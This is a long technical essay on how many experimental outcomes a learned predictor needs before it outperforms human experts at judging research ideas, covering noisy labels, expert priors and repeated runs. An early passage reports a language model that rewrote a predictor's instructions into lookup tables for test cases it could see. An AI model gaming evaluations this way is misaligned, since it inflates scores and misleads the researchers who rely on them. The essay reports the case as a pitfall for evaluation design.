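When a test is small, a statistically significant result can greatly exaggerate the true difference. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulates a comparison of two models whose accuracies truly differ by 2 points. With 500 test examples, only about a quarter of the comparisons reach significance, and those show nearly twice the true difference on average. Noisy labels make this worse. With 100 pairs, a label flip rate of 25 percent and a true gap of 10 points between learner and expert, the measured gap must reach about 12 points to be significant, which becomes about 25 after correction for noise. About one such test in eight would reach that threshold, and a laboratory that reported only those tests would exaggerate the learner's lead at least two and a half times.

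Dooskin's own prediction tool shows how quickly an early result can disappear. It first achieved a kappa of 0.35 on the cases where all of its votes agreed, but its kappa on 33 new cases was −0.10. Its accuracy on the new cases was 76 percent, whereas always predicting that the new page would win would have scored 94 percent. A learner should therefore also have to beat the simplest rule that fits the data, such as always predicting that the new method wins.

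Old test data are another reason for doubt, because a model's training data may include the outcomes. All eight tasks in Bansal and colleagues' study come from past competitions with public leaderboards. In one, the task is to predict whether a request for a free pizza succeeded. Adding a column that shows the giver's name, where known, raised the score by 2.75 standard deviations, and Opus 5.5 predicted 2.96. That prediction could have come from inference, since a giver is known only if somebody gave a pizza, or from a discussion of the competition in the training data, and the prediction alone isn't enough to tell which. The safest test uses experiments that finished after the learner's training data ended. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their eight tasks private for a similar reason.

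Results can also leak through the laboratory's own software. In one of Dooskin's experiments, a language model rewrote the predictor's instructions to improve the predictor's score. The model had access to the identifiers of the test cases, and an audit found that some of the instructions it wrote had become lookup tables for those cases. A subtler leak occurs when the learner sees the finished code but the expert sees only the proposal, because the code may reveal that the idea was hard to implement.

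Finally, the learner may have beaten an expert who had too little time to think. The researchers who labelled *TASTE* had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes with a partner for every 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. A reader of *TASTE* objected that this was too little for a considered opinion, and that the models were also constrained, because they used few words of reasoning and couldn't search the web. The misreadings in the transcripts support the objection about the humans. On an earlier set of longer proposals, agreement was around 50 percent, and Baig and colleagues concluded that the reviewers had needed more time as well as a discussion. A laboratory can check for this problem by giving its experts a random part of the test again, with an hour per pair and access to the literature. If their accuracy rises by as much as the learner's lead, the learner has only beaten the experts'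 quick judgments.

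## Estimating when the learner overtakes the expert

The point at which the learner overtakes the expert is easiest to calculate when both are estimating a single number, such as the effect of one change to a training recipe.

### What an expert's estimate is worth

Suppose an expert predicts the true effect of a change, and such predictions have an error variance of b². The laboratory can instead run the change n times and average the results, which gives an error variance of σ²/n. The average becomes more accurate than the expert when σ²/n falls below b², so the data win after

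n = σ²/b²

outcomes. If σ is 1 point and b is 0.2 points, that takes 25 outcomes.

Statisticians call this number the effective sample size of the expert's prior. Morita, Thall and Müller (2008), in *Determining the Effective Sample Size of a Parametric Prior*, define it by starting from a nearly empty prior and updating it with m imagined observations. The effective sample size is the m that brings the sharpness of the updated distribution's peak closest to that of the expert's prior. For a bell curve, this gives σ²/b². The definition also works for success rates. If an expert believes that about 30 percent of changes help, as firmly as someone who started with no opinion and then saw 3 successes in 10 trials, the expert's prior is worth 10 observations.

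The value of a prior depends on how noisy the experiments are as well as on the expert. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* turned expert opinion about a drug for Crohn's disease into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.70. If σ, the standard deviation of a single patient's result, is 3.5, that opinion is as informative as results from (3.5/1.70)², or about four, patients. If σ is 8, it is as informative as results from about 22. A laboratory with noisy experiments therefore has more reason to listen to its experts than one with clean experiments, even if the experts are equally good.

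The effective sample size can also reveal overconfidence. In a planned trial of two cancer drugs, Morita and colleagues found that the priors for the two drugs on their own had effective sample sizes of 547 and 757 patients. They suggest that a clinician whose opinion came from trials of about 100 patients should reconsider it after seeing such numbers. The prior for the whole model, including how the drugs act together, was worth only 1.5 patients. An expert in machine learning may also know a lot about what each of two changes does but little about what they do together. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) notes that in models with many linked quantities, a prior's nominal number of observations can differ from the number it is actually worth.

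Measuring b is better than asking the expert for it. When an expert predicts the results of single runs, the average squared miss is b² + σ², because each run adds its own noise. Suppose the expert's typical miss in the running example is 0.56 points. Then b² is 0.56² − 0.5² ≈ 0.06, so b is about 0.25 points and each prediction is worth four runs.

### The crossover for a learned rule

Four runs take few resources, but they provide little information about any other change. To judge untested changes, the learner must learn a general rule from noisy comparisons.

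Let g be the accuracy of the best rule the learner could find minus the expert's accuracy. A learner with limited data will fall short of the best rule by some excess error. It overtakes the expert when this excess error drops below g.

In *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, Massart and Nédélec (2006) call the worst-case bound on this excess error "over-pessimistic" and the assumption of perfect labels "over-optimistic". They prove that the error shrinks nearly as fast with noisy labels as with perfect ones if no pair's label is close to 50/50.

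The earlier bounds for symmetric noise used the slow rate when no rule is perfect and the fast one when some rule is. Setting the allowed excess error in each bound equal to g gives, for effective complexity d and flip rate η,

pessimistic estimate: n = d / ((1 − 2η)²g²)

optimistic estimate: n = d / ((1 − 2η)²g).

Both estimates include the inflation factor for noisy labels and set unknown constants to one. They assume that the records are independent and resemble the pairs the learner will later judge, that noise is equally likely to flip either label, and that the learner can find the rule that fits best. The pessimistic estimate allows any number of close calls, while the optimistic one requires the best rule to have a clear advantage over chance on every pair.

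Take d = 100, a flip rate of 25 percent and a best rule that is right 85 percent of the time. The inflation factor is 4, so d/(1 − 2η)² is 400. Against an expert who is right 70 percent of the time, g is 0.15 and the estimates are

400/0.15 ≈ 2,700 and 400/0.15² ≈ 18,000 outcomes.

Against an 80 percent expert, g is 0.05 and the learner needs 8,000 to 160,000 outcomes. This expert is only ten points better than the first, but the learner needs three times as many outcomes by the optimistic estimate and nine times as many by the pessimistic one.

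The laboratory described at the start never has the equivalent of more than 10,000 fresh comparisons, because its records go out of date. By the optimistic estimates, its learner would overtake the weaker expert in the first year and the stronger one in the third, but by the pessimistic estimates it would overtake neither.

### How far to trust the two estimates

The optimistic formula gives a slightly low estimate when the best rule errs on 15 percent of pairs, because whatever the proposals leave out acts as additional noise. If the errors are spread evenly, a label agrees with the best rule's choice 67.5 percent of the time instead of 75 percent, which raises the estimate from 2,700 to about 3,800. The formula also omits the logarithmic factor, which Massart and Nédélec show is unavoidable for weighted sums of attributes and which could raise the estimate severalfold.

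In reality, the best rule's errors probably cluster on close pairs. If close pairs are as common as in the running example, the bound that Hanneke and colleagues proved grows as 1/g^1.5. With the same factor for noise, the learner would overtake the 70 percent expert after about 6,900 outcomes and the 80 percent expert after about 36,000.

A learner can also do much better than the optimistic estimate, because the bounds have to hold even for unfavourable problems. Suppose the right rule is a weighted sum of 100 attributes, everything follows bell curves, and the learner fits the correct model to comparisons from the running example. A standard calculation of how precisely the learner can estimate the weights suggests that it would pass the 80 percent expert after roughly 1,500 comparisons and the 70 percent expert after a few hundred. This shows that 8,000 is not a minimum, although few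 laboratories can count on having the right model from the start.

### Which input matters most

The next table gives both estimates for other values of d and η, with the best rule still at 85 percent.

| Effective complexity d | Flip rate η | Outcomes to pass a 70% expert | Outcomes to pass an 80% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 210 to 1,400 | 630 to 13,000 |
| 20 | 25% | 530 to 3,600 | 1,600 to 32,000 |
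| 20 | 40% | 3,300 to 22,000 | 10,000 to 200,000 |
| 100 | 10% | 1,000 to 6,900 | 3,100 to 63,000 |
| 100 | 25% | 2,700 to 18,000 | 8,000 to 160,000 |
| 100 | 40% | 17,000 to 110,000 | 50,000 to 1 million |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 to 69,000 | 31,000 to 630,000 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 27,000 to 180,000 | 80,000 to 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 40% | 170,000 to 1.1 million | 500,000 to 10 million |

The flip rate has a large effect, but it is the easiest input to measure. A couple of hundred repeated runs are enough to estimate the inflation factor to within a factor of two.

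The estimates are most sensitive to g, the gap between the expert's accuracy and the best rule's, when that gap is small. If the expert in the example is right 83 percent of the time instead of 80, g falls from 0.05 to 0.02 and the range becomes 20,000 to 1 million. Measuring g is also hard because both accuracies are uncertain. If the expert's accuracy is 80 percent give or take five points, g could be anywhere from zero to 0.10. The best rule's accuracy is even less certain, since nobody has found that rule yet.

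When the expert performs far below the best rule, effective complexity, d, matters most. The number of outcomes needed is only proportional to d, but reasonable guesses for d can differ by a factor of 20.

### When no number is enough

If g is zero or negative, the learner will never overtake the expert. This can easily happen when the expert knows things that the written proposals leave out. Suppose an expert remembers that the laboratory's software handles very long documents badly. A learner that sees only the proposals can't predict which of them will run into this problem, even with another 100,000 outcomes. The laboratory would have to add the missing information to the proposals, for example by including the relevant code.

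The class of rules may also be too simple, or the labels may be biased against one type of idea. A more flexible learner has a more accurate best rule, which makes g larger, but d is usually larger too. Suppose a simple learner has d = 20 and a best rule that is right 78 percent of the time, while a flexible one has d = 1,000 and could reach 88 percent. If the expert is right 75 percent of the time and the flip rate is 25 percent, the simple learner needs about 2,700 outcomes on the optimistic estimate and 89,000 on the pessimistic one. The flexible learner needs about 31,000 and 240,000. The simple learner passes this expert sooner, but only the flexible one can pass an expert who is right 80 percent of the time.

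### Combining the expert with the data

The laboratory doesn't have to choose between the expert and the data. For a single quantity, it can average the two estimates, giving a weight w to the data and 1 − w to the expert. If the expert is as likely to guess too high as too low, and the expert's error is independent of the noise in the runs, the error variance of the average is

w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²b².

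This is smallest when each estimate's weight is proportional to its precision, which is one divided by its error variance. Writing r = σ²/b² for the expert's effective sample size, the best weight for the data is

w = n/(n + r),

and the error variance becomes σ²/(n + r). The expert counts as r extra outcomes, so the average is more accurate than either source alone. With σ = 1, b = 0.2 and n = 25, the expert and the data each have a typical error of 0.20, while the average has 0.14.

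Such an average is better than the expert from the first outcome, so it has no crossover point. The expert's weight shrinks as data accumulate, and in this example it is one half after 25 outcomes and one tenth after 225.

The same applies to predicting winners. Suppose an expert and a learner are each right 70 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and both their errors and the true gaps follow bell curves. Averaging their predicted gaps raises accuracy to about 75 percent. If the learner is right only 65 percent of the time, averaging still raises accuracy from the expert's 70 percent to 73 percent, so a learner can be useful long before it overtakes the expert.

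All of this depends on the expert's errors being independent of the learner's. An expert who formed an opinion from the same archive adds nothing to a learner that has already made full use of it, and averaging the two would count the same results twice. Experts and language models have also read many of the same papers, so they probably share some mistakes, which averaging doesn't remove.

### How overconfidence spoils the combination

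Choosing the right weights also requires knowing b. Suppose the expert claims a typical error of 0.05 when it is really 0.2. The opinion would then be treated as worth 400 outcomes when it is worth only 25. After 100 outcomes, the expert's opinion would get 80 percent of the weight, and the average would have a typical error of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the data alone. After 400 outcomes, the average's error would fall to 0.10, a level the data alone would have reached after about 94.

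A little overconfidence does less harm. With n outcomes, an expert who claims to be worth r′ outcomes and is really worth r makes the average worse than the data alone only if

n(r′/r − 2) > r′.

This can't happen if the claim is at most twice the true value, which means understating the typical error by up to about 30 percent. With the 16-fold exaggeration in the example, it happens after 28 outcomes.

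Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae (2014), in *Being an informed Bayesian*, allow a prior's sample size to be negative for this reason. In their notation, −0.3 with 100 data points means that a conflicting prior leaves the analysis about as uncertain as 70 points would with a neutral prior. In similar terms, the overconfident expert above counts as about −300 outcomes when the laboratory has 400. Jones, Trangucci and Chen (2020), in *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact*, note that the damage also depends on the particular data. A prior centred far enough from the data can move the result by any amount, so no fixed number of observations describes its effect.

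If the expert predicts a gain of 3 points, 25 runs show an average gain of zero, and each estimate has a stated error of 0.2, the weighted average is 1.5 points, which neither source supports. The two estimates differ by far more than their stated errors can explain, so the laboratory should find out why before combining them.

One safeguard is a prior with heavier tails than a bell curve, because its influence fades when the data contradict it. The drawback is that it is harder to say how many observations such a prior is worth. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues, 2019) calculates this for one heavy-tailed prior. A bell curve of the same scale would be worth 100 observations. Two existing methods gave 33 and 133 for the heavy-tailed prior, and the paper's own method gave 67. Neuenschwander and colleagues prefer their method because,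 on average, collecting N more observations raises the total by exactly N, as one would expect of a sample size. The existing methods failed this test in their comparison.

For research judgment, a simpler safeguard is to include the expert's predicted gap as one more attribute in the learner's data. The outcomes then determine the expert's weight, so an expert who exaggerates every gap by the same factor gets a correspondingly smaller weight. This adds only one to d, but the expert has to make a prediction for every training pair, which would take 450 hours for 2,700 pairs at ten minutes each. A laboratory could instead train the learner without the expert, then use a few hundred new pairs to estimate only the relative weights of the learner and the expert.

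### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea of a prior from single quantities to whole rules. Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces them to work by Shawe-Taylor and Williamson and by McAllester. Before seeing the data, the learner spreads a total probability of one over all the rules it might use. This is the prior, P. After training, it has a new distribution, Q, which favours the rules that fit the data. In a common version of the bound, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the average error of rules drawn from Q is at most

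observed error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the learner from its prior. If the learner settles on a single rule, the divergence is ln(1/P), where P is that rule's prior probability. With a million equally likely rules, this is about 13.8, the same logarithm as in the bounds for a finite list. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) describes the method as "a continuous union bound", since the proof for a finite list also adds up the risk from every rule.

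An expert can improve the bound by giving more probability to plausible rules. If the right rule gets a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a million, the divergence falls by half, to 6.9. If a misguided expert gives it one in a trillion, the divergence doubles to 27.6. The divergence replaces d in the pessimistic crossover estimate, so the first expert would roughly halve the number of outcomes needed and the second would roughly double it. The divergence is infinite only if the expert gives the right rule a probability of zero.

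The PAC-Bayes bound holds however bad the prior is, as long as the learner fixed the prior before seeing the data. This makes it safer than averaging with a fixed weight, which relies on the expert's stated error. But the bound limits disagreement with the recorded labels, so the learner still has to divide the margin by 1 − 2η to get the margin for the true labels.

### How much a language model has left to learn

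For a pretrained language model, d counts only what the model still has to learn from the outcomes. Researchers have tried to measure something similar for other tasks, and their results vary widely.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only a small set of numbers and used a fixed random projection to turn them into changes to all the parameters. They looked for the fewest numbers that could reach 90 percent of the accuracy of full training. RoBERTa-Large needed about 200 to recognize paraphrased sentences, and the smaller BERT-Base needed about 1,600. To recognize duplicate questions, RoBERTa-Large needed about 800 and BERT-Base about 8,000. Larger models generally needed fewer, and a given model needed fewer after more pretraining.

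The 90 percent standard is too lenient for estimating when the learner overtakes an expert. If full training reaches 85 percent accuracy, the standard requires only 76.5 percent, which isn't enough to beat an expert at 80 percent. The last few points of accuracy may take many more experimental results to gain than the first few.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller counts with reinforcement learning. Training just 13 parameters raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training 13 parameters to imitate written solutions raised the score only to 83 percent, and imitation generally needed 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to reach the same performance. The paper suggests that a model imitating written solutions has to absorb many irrelevant details,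 while a reward conveys only the relevant information. The number of trained parameters needed therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

Much of the gain from training 13 numbers in the first set-up may have come from adapting to the format of the test. In a second set-up, the same model scored 88 percent on GSM8K without any training and 92 percent with 13 trained numbers.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) counted bits instead, looking for the shortest program that makes a given model perform well. A program's length includes any training data, prompt or parameters it needs. A 4,358-bit program brought one pretrained model to 72 percent on GSM8K, while another pretrained model kept improving until the program reached about 50 billion bits. After developers had given the models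 their usual further training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits helped little, though this training had included the practice problems for GSM8K.

To apply the crossover formulas to these results, we convert bits to d. A choice specified by k bits picks one of 2ᵏ rules, and d is the natural logarithm of that number, or about 0.69k. The 13 trained numbers take up 208 bits, so d is about 144. With a flip rate of 25 percent and g = 0.15, the learner would need between 3,800 and 26,000 outcomes. For 10,000 bits, d is about 6,900 and the range is 180,000 to 1.2 million outcomes. For 50 billion bits, even the optimistic estimate is close to a trillion.

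The larger numbers are upper limits, so a learner may need fewer outcomes than they suggest. A shorter, undiscovered program may exist, and many of the bits may describe things unrelated to accuracy. But the smaller numbers may not apply to research judgment. A model that has read a great deal of school mathematics may need only a little more training to use it, whereas the outcomes of unpublished experiments may depend on facts missing from its training data.

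A laboratory can get a more relevant estimate by training its own learner on samples of increasing size, but two sizes aren't enough. Suppose that, after correction for wrong labels, accuracy is 70 percent with 1,000 outcomes and 77.5 percent with 4,000. If the excess error shrinks as 1/√n, the best rule is right 85 percent of the time, and the learner will pass an expert who is right 80 percent of the time at 9,000 outcomes. If it shrinks as 1/n, the best rule is right only 80 percent of the time, and the learner will never pass that expert.

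A third sample of 16,000 outcomes would help distinguish these cases, since accuracy would be 81.3 percent in the first and 79.4 percent in the second. With a flip rate of 25 percent, the measured difference would be only about one point, and detecting it would take roughly 10,000 test pairs. With clean labels, detecting the full difference would take fewer than 2,000.

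## Repeating experiments or trying new ideas

A laboratory with a fixed budget can run many ideas once each or fewer ideas several times. Repeating a run makes the idea's label more reliable but uses computing time that could have tested another idea. For training a learner, single runs are best when a new idea takes no resources beyond the run itself, and a few runs per idea are better when ideas take a lot of work to devise and implement.

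### The cost of an idea

Averaging k runs of an idea divides the noise in its score by √k. In the running example, where σ = τ, the arctan formula then gives a flip rate of

η = arctan(1/√k) / π.

With one run per idea, 25 percent of labels are wrong and the inflation factor is 4. With four runs per idea, 15 percent are wrong and the factor is 2. Each label is then twice as informative but requires four times as many runs. If new ideas took no effort, the laboratory would therefore have learned twice as much by running four times as many ideas once each.

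Ideas are seldom free, because someone has to think of each one, write the code and fix the bugs. Let c be this fixed cost per idea, in units of one run. An idea that the laboratory runs k times then costs c + k, and the best k is the one that maximizes

(1 − 2η)² / (c + k).

The numerator is the fraction of a clean outcome that each label is worth. The table shows how many clean outcomes 1,000 runs are worth if each idea appears in only one pair.

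| Runs per idea (k) | Flip rate | Inflation factor | Clean outcomes, c = 0 | Clean outcomes, c = 4 | Clean outcomes, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4.0 | 125 | 25.0 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 20% | 2.7 | 92 | 30.8 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 17% | 2.3 | 74 | 31.7 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 15% | 2.0 | 62 | 31.0 | 17.7 |
| 5 | 13% | 1.9 | 54 | 29.8 | 17.9 |

At c = 4, the best choice is three runs per idea. A second run is worthwhile once c exceeds about 1.1, a third once it exceeds 3, and a fourth once it exceeds 5.5. By the optimistic estimate with d = 100, passing the 70 percent expert takes about 2,700 comparisons with one run per idea, or 1,500 with three. At c = 4, using three runs lowers the total effort from the equivalent of 27,000 runs to 21,000. If ideas took no effort to produce, it would raise the total from 5,300 runs to 9,000.

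The value of c depends heavily on the size of the experiments. At $3 per processor-hour, one of Si and colleagues' 25-minute runs on eight processors would cost $10. If a programmer needs two hours at $100 an hour to implement an idea, c is 20 and the laboratory should run each idea about seven times. If an AI agent can do the same work for $5, c is 0.5 and single runs are best. Single runs are also best if the programmer does the work but each run costs $10,000, because c is then only 0.02.

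More noise also favours repetition. At c = 4, the best number of runs per idea is two if σ is half of τ and five if σ is twice τ. When σ is five times τ, 44 percent of single-run labels are wrong, and running each idea four times makes a label 3.7 times as informative. At that noise level, repeating runs is almost as good as trying new ideas even if new ideas take no extra work, and clearly better if they take some.

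This calculation is approximate because it applies the average flip rate to every pair. Repetition hardly changes the labels of wide pairs, which were mostly right already, or those of the closest pairs, which remain nearly random.

A laboratory that trains on average scores instead of winners can check the result in another way. Let ω be the standard deviation of the part of an idea's true effect that its description can't predict. Each idea's average score then differs from the best possible prediction with a variance of ω² + σ²/k. More runs shrink only the second term, while more ideas average out both. The number of ideas needed is proportional to this variance, so the total cost is proportional to

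(c + k)(ω² + σ²/k),

which is smallest when k = (σ/ω)√c. If the best rule is right 85 percent of the time and everything follows bell curves, ω is about 0.45τ, and at c = 4 the best number of runs is four or five. Three runs cost only about 3 percent more than that, but single runs cost 65 percent more. The choice of three runs is therefore fairly safe at this value of c, and the table probably understates how much repetition saves.

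### Evidence from repeated labelling

Researchers who pay people to label pictures or text face the same choice between a second label for an old example and a first label for a new one. The theory is clearest for test sets. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that with a large enough budget, the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers is to collect one label for each example. They first compare simple bounds on the chance of picking the wrong classifier. If each label is right with probability q, and a majority vote of m labels is right with probability M, single labels give the better bound when

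√m > (2M − 1) / (2q − 1).

This is the condition for single runs to do better in the calculation above when c = 0. For three labels, the right-hand side is 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5, while √3 is about 1.73. But comparing two bounds doesn't prove which method is better, so the full proof calculates how fast the actual chance of a mistake shrinks as the budget grows. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings, including small test sets, and found no credible exception under their assumptions.

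Dorner and Hardt point out that majority voting usually works best when all comparisons have the same flip rate. If every comparison in the running example had a 25 percent chance of a wrong label, a majority vote over three repetitions would be wrong 15.6 percent of the time. With the real mixture of close and wide pairs, it is wrong 18.8 percent of the time. Averaging the three scores for each idea lowers the error rate to 16.7 percent, so a laboratory that repeats its experiments should average the scores rather than count wins.

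Dorner and Hardt's theorem applies directly to testing a learner against an expert. They list a substantial cost per example as one exception, and running each test idea three times, as in the earlier example, makes sense only because the expert's time adds to the cost of every pair. Another exception is a weaker predictor that shares the labels' mistakes, for example because it trained on part of the test set. A larger test with single labels can then make the wrong verdict more certain, while repeated labels can reverse it.

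Training is more complicated, because the result depends on how the learner handles noise. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, developed a method that estimates each worker's reliability from how often the worker disagrees with the trained model. They proved a bound on excess error proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β),

where r is the number of labels per example and β measures how misleading those labels still are when combined. For a fixed total number of labels, this bound is lowest at r = 1 if each label is right at least 82.5 percent of the time.

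The running example's labels are right only 75 percent of the time, so that guarantee doesn't cover them. At this noise level, the expression is 4.0 for one label and about 3.3 for four, but this doesn't show that repetition is better, because the bound is loose for single labels. With single labels and equally reliable workers, the method picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. That rule's excess error grows as 1/(1 − 2η), which is 2 here, rather than as the square of that. So the 82.5 percent threshold probably comes from the proof and isn't a real limit.

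The experiments support this. Khetan and colleagues simulated workers who labelled CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten categories. A fifth of the workers were always right and the rest guessed, so only about 28 percent of labels were correct. With the total number of labels fixed, the new method still did best with one label per picture. The same was true on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and with real workers' labels for MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. An older method, which can't judge workers from single labels, improved as the number of labels per picture rose from one to five.

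Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, had found more cases where repetition helps. They added artificial errors to 12 datasets and trained decision trees, which classify an example through a series of questions about its attributes. Their cost per example also had the form c + k. When each label was right 60 percent of the time and an unlabelled example cost as much as three labels, five labels per example beat one on 11 datasets and tied on the other. The formula above also gives repetition the advantage at these costs, making it about 1.7 times as efficient, because a majority vote of five such labels is right 68 percent of the time.

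They also found that relabelling could work better than adding examples even when new examples were free, which should never happen according to the formula. On a dataset of mushrooms with 60 percent correct labels, relabelling the same 100 examples worked better than adding new ones. With 80 percent correct labels and a starting set of 50 examples, adding new ones worked better. The formula probably failed in the first case because it assumes that the learner's effective complexity stays fixed, whereas a decision tree can keep adding questions until it fits individual wrong labels.

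*Quantity vs Quality* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2022) also found that neural networks benefit from repeated labels. The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 20 percent of the labels made wrong. A network trained on the majority vote of three labels per image reached 99 percent accuracy after 5.5 million labels, while one trained on single labels needed 28 million. When 80 percent of the labels were wrong, networks trained on one or three labels per image learned nothing, although the correct digit was still the most common label.

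However, MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so after 5.5 million labels, each image had received about 90 labels. No new images were left for either network by then, so the experiment mainly compared two ways of using repeated labels. It provides little evidence about a laboratory that can still find new ideas.

Their poker experiment is more relevant because it did not use such a small, fixed set of examples. A network had to predict which of two hands was more likely to win. Each label came from dealing the remaining cards at random, so it depended partly on chance, as a run's result depends partly on its seed. Networks trained with fewer deals per example learned faster at first but generally reached a lower peak. This is evidence against always using one label per example, though part of the effect may come from noisy training updates, which smaller steps or larger batches can also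 reduce.

For language models, the evidence favours labelling new examples over relabelling the same ones. According to Dorner and Hardt, *Clean or Annotate* (2021) found that, at realistic noise levels, fine-tuning works better with one label each for more examples than with several labels each for fewer. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (October 2026) found something similar when predicting how a panel of people would label emotions in conversations. In all 15 settings, spreading a fixed number of labels over more items worked better than concentrating them on fewer, and the difference was significant in 14. On three datasets, the second label for an item improved predictions only 32 to 38 percent as much as the first. In the running example, a second run of each idea adds 48 percent as much value as the first.

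A laboratory that trains a language model on ideas that take little compute to test should therefore start by running each idea once. It can test this choice on a small scale by training one copy of the model on single-run results for 900 ideas and another on three-run averages for 300 of them.

### When repetition is worth the cost

Once a laboratory has tried all its distinct ideas, it can only repeat them. With 200 possible changes and a budget of 600 runs, for example, it can run each change three times. The same thing happens less visibly when an AI system keeps proposing slight variations of one change. Each variation teaches the learner little more than a repeat would, but still costs the laboratory c.

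Some repeats are also needed to measure the noise, because single runs don't separate wrong labels from the learner's mistakes. Khetan and colleagues avoid the need for repeats by assuming that some rule in the class is perfect, which is unlikely for research judgment. Despite their theorem, Dorner and Hardt advise collecting several labels for a small sample before building a large test set. The 216 repeated runs that gave a usable estimate of the flip rate would be a small part of a laboratory's budget of several thousand runs.

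Deciding whether to adopt a particular idea also takes repeated runs, because the laboratory can't rely on evidence pooled from other ideas. In the running example, an idea that scores one point above the mean in a single run is, on average, only half a point better than the mean. The laboratory should therefore do extra runs for the few ideas it may adopt.

It may also want to know how variable a recipe is. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied how many people should rate each item in a test when their disagreement is part of what the test measures. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten ratings per item. This is consistent with Dorner and Hardt, who only wanted to know which classifier agreed more often with the majority. Similarly, single runs can show which type of recipe tends to score higher, but not how often a particular recipe fails.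 If a recipe fails in one run out of five, the chance of missing the problem is 80 percent with a single run and 11 percent with ten.

Finally, repetition can protect against a wrong model of the noise. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) shows that when the learner's model fits the data, training on all the individual labels works better than training on majority votes. When the model doesn't fit, learning from majority votes is slower but more robust. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2025) prove that a learner with even a slightly wrong model may never find the best classifier from raw labels, but can still find it from combined labels.

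A laboratory that repeats its runs should therefore store every score separately. It can then train one learner on the individual scores and another on their averages, and compare the two on new ideas. If the learner trained on averages is clearly better, the model of the noise is probably wrong, and correcting it may take less work than repeating every future experiment.

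## What trained systems have needed

The crossover estimates run from about 200 outcomes to 10 million, largely because it is hard to estimate how much a language model still has to learn. Four studies that trained models to judge research ideas show how much data was enough in practice, but not the minimum needed. Two of them, one by Wen and colleagues and one by Mule and colleagues, trained on experimental results. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) used the standing of the journal that had published each study. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citation counts.

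| Study | Training examples | What the label records | Trained model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 6,000 pairs | Which idea won on more benchmarks | 77.0% of 1,585 pairs; 64.4% of 45 pairs | Expert majority vote, 48.9% of the 45 pairs |
| Mule and colleagues | 10,619 pairs | Which idea scored higher on one leaderboard | 77.1% of 869 pairs | GPT-5 without training, 61.1% |
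| Gong and colleagues | 4,479 management studies | Which of four tiers the journal belongs to | 59.2% of 120 studies | Expert majority vote, 41.6% of 89 studies |
| Tong and colleagues | 720,341 pairs | Which paper has more citations | 82.7% of 1,000 pairs | GPT-5.4 without training, 81.6% |

A model that guessed at random each time would score 25 percent in every row, because the management study has four equally common tiers and in the others a model has to pick the right idea twice, with the pair shown in both orders.

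### What the labels record

Journal tiers and citations are social outcomes. Gong and colleagues had a language model reduce each article to a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results. Experts sorted 19 management journals into four tiers, and each pitch was labeled with its journal's tier. Execution, writing and the choice of reviewers also affect where a study appears, so even a perfect judge of ideas would get some labels wrong. A model could also do well without judging quality, by learning which topics the journals in each tier like to publish. Gong and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that untrained models score near chance, but a model could still learn the pattern during training.

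Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield and period and kept a training pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30 percent of the higher count. For the main test, they required differences of at least 32 citations and 50 percent. If each paper collected citations independently and at a steady rate, the label on a training pair with counts of 26 and 18 would have about an 11 percent chance of being wrong about which paper attracts more citations in the long run. For a test pair with counts of 64 and 32, the chance would be below 0.1 percent. Real citations come in bursts, so both figures are too low, but the test labels are clearly much more reliable than the training labels.

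Two methods can reduce the noise in experimental results with little extra work. Wen and colleagues took a majority vote over an average of just over three benchmarks per pair, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. With three independent benchmarks, the vote would help as much as a vote over three repeated runs, lowering a flip rate of 25 percent to about 16 percent. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because the benchmarks often test the same trained model, and a lucky training run can raise all of its scores together.

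Mule and colleagues removed pairs with close scores. If leaderboard scores were as noisy as those in the running example, gaps of one, two and three standard deviations would point to the wrong idea 24, 8 and 2 percent of the time, respectively. For their mixture of gaps, the flip rate would be about 17 percent, compared with 25 percent for all pairs, and the inflation factor would fall from 4 to about 2.2. With half as much noise, removing close pairs would lower the flip rate from 15 to about 5 percent.

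Removing close pairs also makes the test easier. The trained model was right on 71 percent of pairs with a gap of about one standard deviation and on about 85 percent of those with wider gaps. A laboratory also has to judge the close pairs. If the model were right on 58 percent of them, its accuracy over all pairs would be roughly 70 percent.

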